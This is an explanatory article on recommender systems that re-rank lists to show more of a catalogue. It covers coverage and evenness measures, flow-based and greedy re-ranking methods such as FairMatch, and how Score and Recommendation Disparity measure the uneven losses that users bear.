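# Aggregate Diversity and User Fairness in Recommender Systems That Re-rank for Variety

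## How recommendation lists are made and re-ordered

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as films, products or job vacancies, to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Most systems consider each user separately and choose the items that user will probably like best. Taken together, though, the lists tend to draw on a small part of the catalogue. A platform that wants to show more of it can re-rank the lists, which means changing their order or content after the system has made its predictions, without retraining the underlying model. Every item that re-ranking adds to a user's list pushes another item out. How the resulting losses are distributed among users is a separate question from how much variety the platform gains.

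### From predictions to lists

Adomavicius and Kwon (2011), in *Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity*, divide the work of a typical system into two phases. First, the system estimates how much each user would like each item they have not tried. This estimate is the predicted score, usually on the scale users rate on, such as one to five stars. Then the system sorts each user's candidate items by predicted score and shows the N highest, where N is a small number such as 5 or 10. These items form the user's top-N list, and each place in the list is a slot.

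Here are some made-up predicted scores for four users and five films that none of them has seen:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Ben | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Chloe | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Dev | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

If N is 2, all four users get films A and B. Each user has the best possible list according to the system's estimates, but films C, D and E appear in no one's list.

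The scores commonly come from collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's ratings from other users' ratings, without considering what the items are about. To score film C for Ana, a nearest-neighbour method finds the people whose past ratings are most like hers (the closest 50 in Adomavicius and Kwon's experiments) and averages their ratings of film C, giving more weight to people more similar to her. A common variant compares films instead of people, and scores film C from Ana's own ratings of films with a similar pattern of ratings.

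Matrix factorization gives every user and every film a short row of numbers. To predict a user's rating of a film, the system multiplies the two rows position by position and adds up the products. For example, a user row of (1.5, 0.5) and a film row of (2, 1) give 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the known ratings, and the system then calculates the missing ratings in the same way.

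### Why a few items fill most of the slots

In almost any catalogue, a few films, called the head, have many ratings each, while the rest, called the long tail, have few. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) divides the long tail into a middle group with around 60% of all interactions and a larger group of obscure items with roughly 20%, which leaves about a fifth for the head. Part of this skew has nothing to do with software. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) point out in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised than others, and some songs appeal to more people.

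A niche film has few ratings in this record, so a nearest-neighbour method has little to average when predicting its score. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) shows that matrix factorization is limited by the length of its rows. If each row holds just one number, a user's number can only scale the films' scores or, if it is negative, reverse their order, so the model can produce only two rankings: the popularity ranking and its reverse. With m items and rows of length d, the number of different ordered top-N lists the model can produce is at most m raised to the smaller of N and 2d. For a list of five, row length no longer affects this bound once d reaches 3, and real models use dozens or hundreds of numbers per row, so the paper's experiments are more informative than the bound. In those experiments, models with longer rows could reach more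 of the catalogue, and some pairs of models with almost the same accuracy differed widely in how much of it they recommended.

The second phase exaggerates any bias in the first, because a film either gets a slot in a list or is left out. In the table, film C is the third choice of three of the four users and scores only 0.3 below film B for Ana, but it appears in no list.

Adomavicius and Kwon counted how many different films three algorithms recommended, using ratings of 1,919 films by 2,830 users of MovieLens, a film-rating website. Each user received five recommendations, for a total of 14,150. User-based nearest neighbours recommended 190 different films, the item-based variant 200, and matrix factorization 507. Many decent alternatives were available, since each user typically had 500 to 800 films with a predicted score above 3.5.

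Popularity only partly explains why recommendations concentrate on a few titles. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019) tuned four collaborative-filtering algorithms to about the same accuracy on another set of MovieLens ratings, and plotted each film's number of ratings against its number of recommendations. Under all four, many films almost never appeared. With the nearest-neighbour methods, the films that did appear were mostly the ones with many ratings. With biased matrix factorization, which adds to each film's score an amount that is the same for every user, popularity had almost no link to how often a film was recommended, but the lists still concentrated on a few titles. The added amount may be enough to cause this, since a film with a large one gets a higher score for every user.

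Concentration can also reinforce itself. Users can only click on items they see, and their clicks become training data for the next round, so items that were already recommended score even higher. When Ohsaka and Togashi simulated this cycle, models that used short vectors to represent users and items kept collecting data on only a small proportion of the items.

### Who wants more of the catalogue on show

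Users may want variety because they learn little from a list of hits. Many also like less popular items. Abdollahpouri and colleagues found that more than 4,000 of the 6,040 users in their data gave at least a fifth of their ratings to films outside the most popular 20%.

Sellers and creators have a more direct stake, since an item that never appears is unlikely to sell. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) treat long-tail recommendation as partly a fairness problem, because a system should not excessively favour creators who are already well known and perhaps well funded.

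The platform has commercial reasons to recommend less popular items. Customers might have bought the bestseller anyway, so recommending it may add no sale. Adomavicius and Kwon give the example of Netflix in its rental days, when older and obscure films cost it less to license than new releases. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* that sellers who get no exposure may leave.

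Installing a recommender does not by itself make sales more diverse. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a large field test at a North American retailer in which recommendations raised sales of niche items but raised sales of popular items more, and the overall diversity of sales fell.

Popular items can be good recommendations. They may be what most people want and what earns the platform most, and a list full of obscure titles can put users off. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on the subject and found very few studies with real users or live systems. Most papers assume that people benefit from seeing more of the less popular items, but hardly any test this assumption.

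### Variety in one list and variety across lists

"Diversity" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Individual diversity is how much the items in a single user's list differ from one another. Aggregate diversity, also called catalogue coverage, is the number or share of catalogue items that appear in at least one user's list.

A platform can increase individual diversity, the variety within each user's list, without increasing aggregate diversity, the number of different items it recommends across all users. For example, if a service shows every user the same western, musical, documentary, horror film and romantic comedy, each list is about as varied as it can be, but aggregate diversity is only five films, however many users the service has. Aggregate diversity can also increase without making individual lists more varied. If a service with many users gives each of them five westerns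 and never recommends the same western twice, it shows a large number of films overall, but every list contains only one genre.

Aggregate diversity is also a poor measure of fairness to items, because it counts an item as covered after one appearance. Exposure is a better starting point. Zhao and colleagues define it as the number of users whose lists contain the item, while other definitions give more weight to slots near the top. If 1,000 users each have five slots and the catalogue has 100 films, five hits could fill 981 slots each and the other 95 films one slot each. Coverage would be 100%, but those 95 films would share 1.9% of the exposure. An equal division would give each film 50 slots.

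Item fairness is how evenly, or how much in proportion to merit, exposure or utility is divided among items. Equal and merit-based division can differ, since a film that few people would enjoy may deserve fewer than 50 slots. Both standards require measuring how much each item receives, so Ohsaka and Togashi report coverage alongside a Gini coefficient of the items' appearances, an inequality measure that is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a single item holds everything.

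Adomavicius and Kwon cite earlier work on several rating datasets in which the number of distinct items recommended correlated highly with measures of how recommendations were distributed across all items. This gives some reason to trust the count as a guide to the distribution in ordinary lists, but less reason when a method maximizes the count, because such a method gains nothing from showing an item a second time.

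### Whose slot?

The total number of slots is fixed at the number of users multiplied by N, so a film that enters one list has to replace another film there. If the list held the films with the user's highest predicted scores, the replacement leaves that user worse off, at least according to the predictions, unless the two films' scores are equal.

If the platform wants films C and D from the earlier table to appear as well as A and B, it could put C and D in Ana's list, since nobody else has scores as high for either of them. Ana then loses A and B, and the total for her two slots falls from 9.4 to 8.5. Alternatively, it could replace film B with film C in Ana's list and with film D in Chloe's, which lowers Ana's total by 0.3 and Chloe's by 0.6. Both plans show four of the five films and lower the users' combined total by 0.9 points, but under the first plan the whole loss falls on Ana.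 Neither the coverage figure nor the average loss reflects this difference.

User fairness is how evenly list quality, or the loss from re-ranking, is spread across users. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, argued that research on diversity had overlooked it. They imagine an online store that recommends its highly rated goods to rich customers and tries out its new, unproven goods on poor ones. This raises aggregate diversity, but the poor customers get worse lists, and the new goods also suffer because they only reach people who may not buy them.

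A loss in predicted score may not mean an equal loss in enjoyment, since Ana might love film C. On average, though, the scores are informative. Across the recommendation lists that Adomavicius and Kwon tested, the average predicted score correlated at about 0.97 with the share of recommended films that users had actually rated 4 or 5.

### The MovieLens ratings

Much of the evidence on whose slot goes comes from MovieLens. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs the website, where members rate films and get recommendations in return, and has released the ratings in several sizes. Three of them give an idea of the range:

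| Version | Users | Films | Ratings | Share of user–film pairs with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 6.3% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | about 3,900 | 1,000,209 | about 4% |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 27,278 | 20,000,263 | 0.5% |

The smallest data set in this family dates from 1997 and 1998, and Leonhardt and colleagues used it. Few data sets in the field are used as much as this family. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) cites reviews in which between 40% and 84% of papers used some version of it, and Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, found that films were the most common domain across 517 papers. Results are therefore easy to compare, but they also share the same peculiarities.

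One of these is how the ratings were collected. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied members who joined and finished rating between 2015 and 2018, and found that 49% of them entered all their ratings within a single day. These members were recalling films they had seen earlier, which cost no money and took little effort, so the task was very different from choosing what to watch tonight. The site also chose which films to show them. The first 15 came from a restricted pool of mostly well-known titles, and later ones came from the site's own recommendation algorithm. Some of the long tail in MovieLens therefore probably results from the site's recommendations, and a film may have few ratings because few members had the chance to rate it.

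The usual test of accuracy hides some of a user's ratings and checks whether the top-N list recovers them. A film the user never rated counts as a miss, even if they would have loved it, and obscure films are the most likely to be unrated. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) identifies this as popularity bias in the test and reports an attempt to correct it by asking 51 members for 31,236 judgments of films they had not rated before. Because of this bias, the usual test tends to overstate what a user loses when an obscure film takes a slot in the list.

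The other peculiarity is that GroupLens removed everyone with fewer than 20 ratings from MovieLens 100K. The 20M version has the same minimum. Both datasets therefore lack newcomers and occasional visitors, the people a real system knows least about, so researchers can't use these ratings to study how re-ranking affects someone who has rated three films.

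## Aggregate diversity and the re-ranking methods that raise it

Adomavicius and Kwon measure how much of a platform's catalogue is recommended by counting the different items across all users' top-N lists, a metric they call diversity-in-top-N. This count cannot exceed the total number of slots in those lists or the number of items that score well enough to enter at least one list.

### Coverage and evenness

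A system can recommend every item at least once and still give a few popular items nearly all the exposure. In *Incorporating Aggregate Diversity in Recommender Systems using Scalable Optimization Approaches*, Muter and Aytekin (2017) therefore also measure how evenly items share the recommendation slots, using entropy and a version of the Gini coefficient. Both are calculated from each item's share of all slots, written p.

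Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each item's share. It peaks at ln n when all n items have equal shares. The Gini coefficient is [Σ (2k − n − 1) p_k] / (n − 1), where p_k is the share of the kth item when items are sorted from least to most shown. Muter and Aytekin's version, Gini-diversity, reverses the scale so that 1 means all shares are equal, and anyone comparing papers has to check which direction each one uses.

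In *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) propose measuring the share of catalogue items that appear at least α times across all lists. This is ordinary coverage when α = 1 and stricter when α is higher.

The table shows these measures for four ways of dividing the slots in the earlier example, which has 1,000 users, five slots per user and 100 films.

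| Division of the 5,000 slots | Coverage | Films shown at least 5 times | Gini coefficient | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 films, 1,000 slots each | 5% | 5% | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| 5 films, 981 slots each; 95 films, 1 slot each | 100% | 5% | 0.94 | 1.76 |
| 50 films, 100 slots each | 50% | 50% | 0.51 | 3.91 |
| 100 films, 50 slots each | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4.61 |

The second row differs from the first in 95 of the 5,000 slots. Coverage rises from 5% to 100%, but the Gini coefficient barely changes, and the second row's entropy is about what six equally shown films would produce. The third row has half the coverage of the second, but its slots are spread far more evenly across films.

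Real recommendations can show a similar gap. Mansoury and colleagues used their algorithm, FairMatch, to re-rank album recommendations that a user-based nearest-neighbour method had made for 2,000 users of the music service Last.fm. FairMatch raised the share of the 6,817 albums that were recommended at least once from 46.1% to 62.6%, but lowered the share recommended at least five times from 12.7% to 10.2%. Exposure still became more even overall, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which fell from 0.833 to 0.745.

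Part of that fall occurred because there were only 20,000 slots, ten per user, which is just under three per album. If every album had appeared about three times, exposure would have been almost perfectly equal, yet the count at α = 5 would have been zero. The stricter count is therefore only informative when α is well below the average number of slots per item.

Evenness across items also differs from evenness across kinds of item. *DPE-Rec* (2026) describes a system that generates bundles of items. On Spotify data, the system covered less of the catalogue than a rival called DDBC but spread its recommendations more evenly over clusters of similar items.

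### Re-ranking by reversed score

Adomavicius and Kwon introduced several re-ranking rules in *Improving aggregate recommendation diversity using ranking-based techniques* (2012). One of them, which serves as the baseline in their graph experiments, turns the usual ranking upside down and recommends the lowest-scoring items that are still good enough. It works as follows:

1. Discard every item whose predicted score for the user is below a floor. In the experiments the floor was 3.5 out of 5.
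2. Choose a ranking threshold somewhere between the floor and the top of the scale.
3. Put the items at or above the threshold first, from the lowest predicted score to the highest.
4. Put the items between the floor and the threshold after them, in the usual order from highest to lowest. These fill slots only if the user has fewer than N items above the threshold.

A threshold near the top of the scale leaves most lists unchanged. Lowering it increases variety but makes the recommendations less accurate.

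In the earlier example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev have two slots each, and films A and B top everyone's ranking. With a threshold of 4.2, four films qualify for Ana, and she gets the two lowest-rated of these, C and D. Only A and B qualify for the other three users, so their lists stay the same. Four of the five films now appear, and Ana bears the whole loss of 0.9 points.

If the threshold drops to 3.8, Ben gets film C in place of A and loses 0.8, while Chloe gets D in place of A and loses 1.1. The users' combined loss triples to 2.8 points, but coverage stays at four films because C and D were already in Ana's list. At 3.5, film E enters through Ben's list, but film A, everyone's favourite, drops out of all four lists, so coverage is still four.

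As the example shows, the rule re-ranks each user's list without checking what other users' lists already contain, so it can lower a user's scores without adding anything to coverage. Users with no more than N items above the threshold lose nothing, and those with a long run of high scores lose the most. But the rule is fast, since the system only has to sort each user's items.

### The greedy heuristic

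Adomavicius and Kwon added a greedy heuristic in *Optimization-Based Approaches for Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity* (2014). Greedy methods build a solution in small steps, taking whichever step looks best at the time. Leonhardt and colleagues describe this one as replacing a user's top recommendations with new ones whose predicted scores exceed a threshold, with the aim of reaching a set increase in aggregate diversity. They do not specify how the heuristic chooses the user, or whether each replacement adds exactly one item to the count.

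A swap raises coverage by one item if the incoming item was in no user's list and the outgoing item remains in another user's list. If the outgoing item was in no other list, the swap adds one item and removes one, so coverage doesn't change.

Even if a greedy method always makes the swap with the smallest loss, how it chooses the user can determine who bears that loss. In the four-user example, the smallest loss from adding a film is 0.3, when C replaces B in Ana's list. Adding film D then loses 0.6, whether it replaces film A in Ana's list or film B in Chloe's. Coverage and total loss are the same either way, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether Ana bears the loss for both films. A program that always went through users in the same order would settle every such tie in favour of the same people. Leonhardt and colleagues ran the 2014 heuristic to find out how unevenly its losses fall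 on users.

### Maximum flow and matching

A greedy method can use up an easy option early and then get stuck. Adomavicius and Kwon's 2011 method avoids this by treating the whole set of lists as a single network-flow problem, in which the task is to send as much as possible through a network of pipes from a source to a sink. The pipes have these capacities:

- from the source to each user, N units, one for each slot;
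- from a user to an item, 1 unit, and only if the item's predicted score for that user is above the floor;
- from each item to the sink, 1 unit.

Flow moves in whole units, and each unit from a user to an item represents a recommendation. Only one unit can leave each item, so recommending the same item again does not increase the flow. The maximum flow therefore equals the largest number of different items that any set of lists can contain, given the floor.

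Matching users with items can solve the same problem. Suppose each of the four users has one slot and the floor is 3.8. Ana can get any film from A to D, Ben can get A, B or C, Chloe can get A, B or D, and Dev can only get A or B. A first pass might match Ana with A, Ben with B and Chloe with D, which leaves nothing for Dev. The algorithm then searches for a chain of reassignments, called an augmenting path, that ends at an unused film. Here Dev takes A from Ana, and Ana takes C. Each augmenting path adds exactly one film to the count. When none remains, coverage is at its maximum.

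For longer lists, a user stays available until the algorithm has matched them with N items. The system then fills any empty slots with the user's highest-scoring remaining items. Filling these slots cannot reduce coverage. To protect accuracy, the platform can raise the minimum score for the matching step. With about 3,000 users and 2,000 films, the calculation took less than 90 seconds.

The matching step treats all user–item links above the minimum score as equally good. Adding film C to Ana's two-film list would lower the list's score by 0.3, and adding it to Ben's would lower his by 0.6, but the flow is the same either way. The order of the search determines which list gets the film. Adomavicius and Kwon start with the users who have the fewest remaining candidates because this made the program faster.

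The capacity of N per user does not limit how much any one user can lose either, because it equals the length of the list. One user can receive N items that nobody else wanted while another keeps all their favourites. A capacity below N would limit how many slots each user gives up in the matching step.

### Choosing cheaper swaps and repeating items

The 2014 work also includes two integer programs, which are optimization problems whose answers must be whole numbers. As Muter and Aytekin restate them, one maximizes the number of different items while keeping the average predicted score above a chosen level. The other maximizes the total predicted score while requiring at least a chosen number of different items. Unlike the flow method, this second program accounts for the predicted score lost in each swap, so it would give film C to Ana rather than Ben. Two plans with the same total still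 rank equally, however unevenly they treat users. Muter and Aytekin report that in the 2014 experiments the more complex methods balanced diversity and accuracy better but took longer to run.

When Muter and Aytekin maximized accuracy at full coverage, unpopular items appeared only once, if at all, much as in the second row of the table of invented films. Their model sets a target of z appearances for every item and subtracts a penalty for each missing appearance. The penalty is the largest drop in total predicted score that the platform will accept for one more appearance. They tested the model on MovieLens 1M, raising z step by step towards an equal division of the slots. As z rose, slots shifted from popular items to unpopular ones, while the average predicted score stayed at around 4.0 or higher.

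Muter and Aytekin use job advertisements to explain why this matters. If every employer pays the same fee, an employer whose advertisement is shown once gets poor value compared with one whose advertisement is seen by thousands of people.

Antikacioglu and Ravi, in *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity*, also work with the number of times each item appears. Their method sets targets for these counts and uses minimum-cost flow to find the lists that deviate least from them. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey that covers re-ranking, says that flow methods give clearer control over exposure than greedy methods but can require too much computation for large real-time systems.

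### FairMatch

FairMatch also solves maximum-flow problems, but uses them to find items that rank high for particular users and appear in few lists. Mansoury and colleagues start from a long list for each user, 50 items in their main experiments, and cut it to ten:

1. Link each item to every user whose long list contains it.
2. Give each link a capacity of λ × (the item's rank in that user's list) + (1 − λ) × (the number of long lists containing the item, rescaled to the same range as the ranks). The top rank is 1, so a link has a low capacity if the item suits the user and few other lists include it. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much relevance counts.
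3. Send the same amount of flow from the source to every item. An item whose links are few or narrow cannot pass it all on and has to send some back. These items become the candidates for promotion.
4. Remove the candidates and their links, and repeat until a round finds no more.
5. In each user's ordinary top ten, replace the most widely shown items with candidates linked to that user.

Another setting, β, limits the share of each user's list that FairMatch can change in its last step. It was 0.6 in the Last.fm experiments, so every user kept at least four of their original ten albums. In the MovieLens experiments it was 1, so FairMatch could replace a whole list. β limits only the number of items replaced, regardless of how much predicted score the user loses.

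On MovieLens, FairMatch raised coverage from 39.2% to 54.4% when it re-ranked lists from Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a matrix-factorization method. Precision, the share of recommended films that were in the user's hidden ratings, fell from 0.332 to 0.322. Antikacioglu and Ravi's method reached only 47.0% coverage, with a precision of 0.314, but it showed slightly more films at least five times (34.3% against 32.3%) and had a lower Gini coefficient (0.749 against 0.796). Which method did better therefore depends on whether the aim is to show many items at least once or to spread exposure evenly.

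FairMatch did less well in the Last.fm test with nearest neighbours. A competing method, FA\*IR, which aims for a minimum proportion of long-tail items in the lists, matched FairMatch's coverage (62.9% against 62.6%) with better precision (0.074 against 0.062). It also showed 17.2% of albums at least five times, against 10.2% for FairMatch. FairMatch is also slower than the methods Mansoury and colleagues compared it with, because it solves a new flow problem in every round.

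### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has also looked for gains before re-ranking begins. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that high ratings are concentrated on popular items. To counter this, they train the model on each rating's percentile among the ratings of the same item, so a 4 counts for less when most people gave the item a 5. They sort the item's ratings from low to high, take the position of the last rating with the same value, multiply it by 100 and divide by the number of ratings plus one. If a film has three ratings of 4 and six of 5, each 4 becomes 100 × 3 / 10 = 30. If it has eight 4s and one 5, each 4 becomes 80.

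With user-based nearest neighbours on MovieLens 1M, this change raised coverage by 48% relative to the original ratings. It lowered accuracy by 7.6%, as measured by nDCG, which gives more credit for hits near the top of a list. In several other tests, both coverage and accuracy improved.

Training on percentiles instead of ordinary ratings also made re-ranking more effective. FairMatch covered 33.5% of MovieLens, with an nDCG of 0.11, when it re-ranked lists of 20 films from a percentile-trained model. Its coverage was 25.3% and its nDCG 0.068 when it re-ranked lists of 100 films from the same kind of model trained on ordinary ratings. Exposure was still very unequal in the better case, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.95.

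Re-ranking for other purposes can raise or lower coverage. *FedFlex* (2025) reports a small user study of Netflix recommendations with a re-ranker that favours items unlike the others in the same list. The number of different titles recommended rose from 35 to 43 with one base model and from 46 to 58 with another, so re-ranking to vary individual lists also raised aggregate diversity. But in *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026), re-ranking reduced catalogue coverage in 16 of 20 combinations of domain and base model.

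### The 2011 results

Much of this work builds on a 2011 experiment in which Adomavicius and Kwon compared the methods on their MovieLens ratings (1,919 films, 2,830 users). They adjusted the thresholds so that each method lowered the average predicted score by the same amount. The table gives the number of different films across all top-5 lists when that score fell by 0.05 rating points.

| Method | User-based neighbours | Item-based neighbours | Matrix factorization |
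|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking (no loss) | 190 | 200 | 507 |
| Random order | 582 | 385 | 659 |
| Reversed score | 648 | 425 | 698 |
| Matching | 1,563 | 1,416 | 1,648 |

With user-based neighbours, coverage rose from 10% of the films to 34% with reversed scores and 81% with matching. Reversing the scores did only slightly better than putting acceptable films in random order, so most of its gain seems to come from moving away from the top of the ranking. Matching gained far more for the same loss because it coordinates users' lists and so fills fewer slots with films that other users already have.

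Adomavicius and Kwon repeated the test on Netflix ratings, and the methods ranked in the same order. One of the Netflix figures, 2,456 different films, must be wrong, since the data set contains only 2,091. The MovieLens figures don't have this problem, but they come from users and films with long rating histories, which gave the methods plenty of acceptable films to choose from. A platform with less data on its users might have to give up more accuracy for the same coverage.

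Longer lists reduced the average loss per slot from placing the extra films, but on rounded figures the total loss stayed about the same. At maximum coverage, the average loss was about 0.5 points per slot with one slot per user, 0.1 with five and 0.05 with ten. For 2,830 users, those list lengths give 2,830, 14,150 and 28,300 slots respectively, so the total loss is about 1,415 points in each case.

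### What an average loss of 0.05 can hide

In the top-5 test, an average loss of 0.05 over 14,150 slots totals about 708 rating points. If all users shared the loss equally, each would lose a quarter of a point across five recommendations, which hardly anyone would notice. The average would be the same if one user in ten lost 0.5 points per slot and nobody else lost anything. Each of those 283 users would lose 2.5 points across their list. If they started from the overall average of 4.36, their average would fall to 3.86.

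The floor of 3.5 would not prevent this, because all their films could still score above it. A floor guarantees a minimum predicted score, but users whose best films score highest can still lose the most. Someone whose top films score 4.9 can lose up to 1.4 points per slot, compared with up to 0.5 for someone whose top films score 4.0.

The coverage figures don't rule out such a concentrated loss either. Raising the count from 190 films to 1,563 requires at least 1,373 slots for the new films, and 283 users together have 1,415. These users might not all have had high enough scores for so many different films, so the real distribution was probably less extreme. But Adomavicius and Kwon reported accuracy only as an average over all users, which would be the same whether the loss was concentrated or more evenly spread.

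## Measures of unequal treatment among users

To tell whether a loss falls on a few users or on everyone, a researcher needs to measure each user's loss and summarise how much the losses differ. Leonhardt and colleagues proposed two such measures in 2018, both of which compare individual users rather than groups.

### Satisfaction ratio and list overlap

Leonhardt and colleagues compare the list each user actually gets with that user's own top-N list, the one the system would have shown without re-ranking. Write R(u) for the actual list of user u, T(u) for the top-N list, and w(u, j) for the user's predicted score for item j. Each user then has two numbers:

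- satisfaction ratio = (sum of w(u, j) over the items in R(u)) / (sum of w(u, j) over the items in T(u))
- list overlap = (number of items in both R(u) and T(u)) / N

Suppose the predicted scores of a user's top five films add up to 24, and re-ranking replaces two of them, lowering the total to 21.6. The satisfaction ratio is then 0.9 and the list overlap is 0.6. Both are 1 for any user whose list stays the same.

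A Gini coefficient then summarises how unequal the users' numbers are. If x(u) is the number for user u and there are n users, the formula is:

Gini = (sum of |x(u) − x(v)| over all ordered pairs of users) / (2n × sum of x(u) over all users)

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two users' values, divided by twice the average value. Score Disparity is the Gini coefficient of the satisfaction ratios, and Recommendation Disparity is the Gini coefficient of the list overlaps.

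In the earlier case, users lose an average of 0.05 points per slot. If everyone starts from an average score of 4.36 and loses 0.05 per slot, Score Disparity is zero. If one user in ten instead loses 0.5 per slot and the rest lose nothing, Score Disparity is about 0.010.

### An example where the measures disagree

Here are the predicted scores of four new users, each of whom gets two items:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
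|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1, 2 and 3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| User 4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Without re-ranking, each user gets A and B, for a total of 9.8. Giving user 4 both C and D shows all four items with the smallest overall loss. Under this concentrated plan, user 4's total falls to 9.3 and nobody else loses anything.

User 4's satisfaction ratio is 9.3 / 9.8 = 0.949, and the others' ratios are 1. User 4 therefore differs from each of the other three users by 0.051. The formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 0.306. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 3.949 gives a Score Disparity of 0.0097. The list overlaps are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so Recommendation Disparity is 6 / (2 × 4 × 3) = 0.25.

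Under a split plan, user 4 gets C in place of B and loses 0.1, while user 1 gets D in place of B and loses 0.6. The total loss is higher, but no one loses both original items.

| | Users' totals (1, 2, 3, 4) | Total loss | Score Disparity | Recommendation Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 9.8, 9.8, 9.8, 9.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated plan | 9.8, 9.8, 9.8, 9.3 | 0.5 | 0.0097 | 0.25 |
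| Split plan | 9.2, 9.8, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.7 | 0.0123 | 0.167 |

The concentrated plan is fairer than the split plan by Score Disparity but less fair by Recommendation Disparity. The results differ because Recommendation Disparity uses list overlap, which counts every replaced item as an equal loss. Under the split plan, users 1 and 4 each lose half their list, although user 1 loses six times as many points as user 4.

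The choice of measure depends on how much one trusts the predicted scores. If they are right, user 4 will hardly mind getting C and D, so it makes sense to put the unfamiliar items there. If the system has overestimated how much user 4 likes them, the concentrated plan spoils that user's whole list. Recommendation Disparity depends only on whether the system correctly picks out each user's top items, so errors in the size of the scores matter less. It also reflects the fact that the most easily pleased user would never see a favourite if the concentrated plan ran every week, which a platform might overlook.

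### What a disparity of zero means

The original lists score zero on both measures by construction, because the list each user receives is judged against that user's original top-N list, and before re-ranking every ratio and overlap is 1. Any change that affects some users more than others raises at least one of the two disparities. A rise from zero shows that the losses are uneven, but it doesn't show that the original lists were fair. If a system predicts well for most people but badly for those with unusual tastes, the second group's original lists are poor even though both disparities are zero. Comparing two re-ranking methods at the same coverage is more informative than comparing either one with the original lists.

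Leonhardt and colleagues write that recommending items that lack newness is unfair to users, but neither of their measures reflects this. A user who gets the same five hits every week has a satisfaction ratio of 1 and a list overlap of 1.

The satisfaction ratio also depends on users' predicted preferences rather than their actual ones. Items at the top of a list are the most likely to have scores that are too high, since an overestimated item has a better chance of getting a slot. Replacing one of them may therefore reduce the user's satisfaction less than the scores suggest. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) similarly warn about their own work that platforms often have only proxies for what people want, such as clicks and likes, and that comparing users fairly requires proxies that mean the same thing for different people.

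The choice of rating scale affects Score Disparity. If the example used a scale from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, every score would be one point lower. The concentrated plan's Score Disparity would rise from 0.0097 to 0.0122, although each user would get the same items as before.

The two disparities also have different ranges. If no score exceeds 5 and a floor excludes items scored below 3.5, no satisfaction ratio can be lower than 0.7, and Score Disparity can't exceed about 0.09, while Recommendation Disparity can come close to 1. A value of 0.04 is therefore high for Score Disparity under such a floor but low for Recommendation Disparity, which matters when interpreting the disparities that Leonhardt and colleagues measured.

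Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that researchers have proposed and adopted many fairness measures without analysing their limits, including whether a formula can divide by zero. Recommendation Disparity divides by zero if no user keeps any original item, because all the overlaps are then 0.

### Levelling down

A Gini coefficient also improves when people who were doing well do worse. Suppose the platform starts from the concentrated plan and replaces B with C in the lists of users 1, 2 and 3. Each of their totals falls by half a point to 9.3, the same as user 4's, and Score Disparity drops to zero. But user 4 gains nothing, and item B no longer appears in any list, so coverage falls from four items to three.

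Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Parfit (1991) argues in *Equality or priority* that if equality is good in itself, then a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some people are better off. Most people find that hard to accept. Parfit's alternative is the priority view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On that view, there is no reason to make users 1 to 3 worse off, since nobody gains.

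Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can reply that levelling down makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) was not satisfied with this reply, because a theory can be right about whether an outcome is better overall and still be wrong about what makes it better. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, by contrast, argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

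Evaluating re-ranking doesn't require settling this argument. Someone who values both equality and welfare needs to measure both, and a Gini coefficient alone doesn't measure welfare. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the habit of measuring only equality "strict egalitarianism by default". They ran example code from FairLearn, a software toolkit for making predictions fairer, on a standard data set. The code narrowed the gap between men's and women's results by improving one group's results and worsening the other's. Reports of such tests usually give only the remaining gap, which doesn't show who gained and who lost.

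As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards that every group must reach. A recommender system could likewise guarantee each user a minimum satisfaction ratio. If the minimum were 0.94, the concentrated plan would pass because its lowest ratio, user 4's, is 0.949. The split plan would fail because user 1's ratio is 0.939.

Some losses to users are not levelling down. In the concentrated plan, user 4's loss allows C and D to be shown, which benefits their makers. The extra losses in the levelled lists benefit no user and reduce the number of items shown.

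### The generalized Lorenz curve

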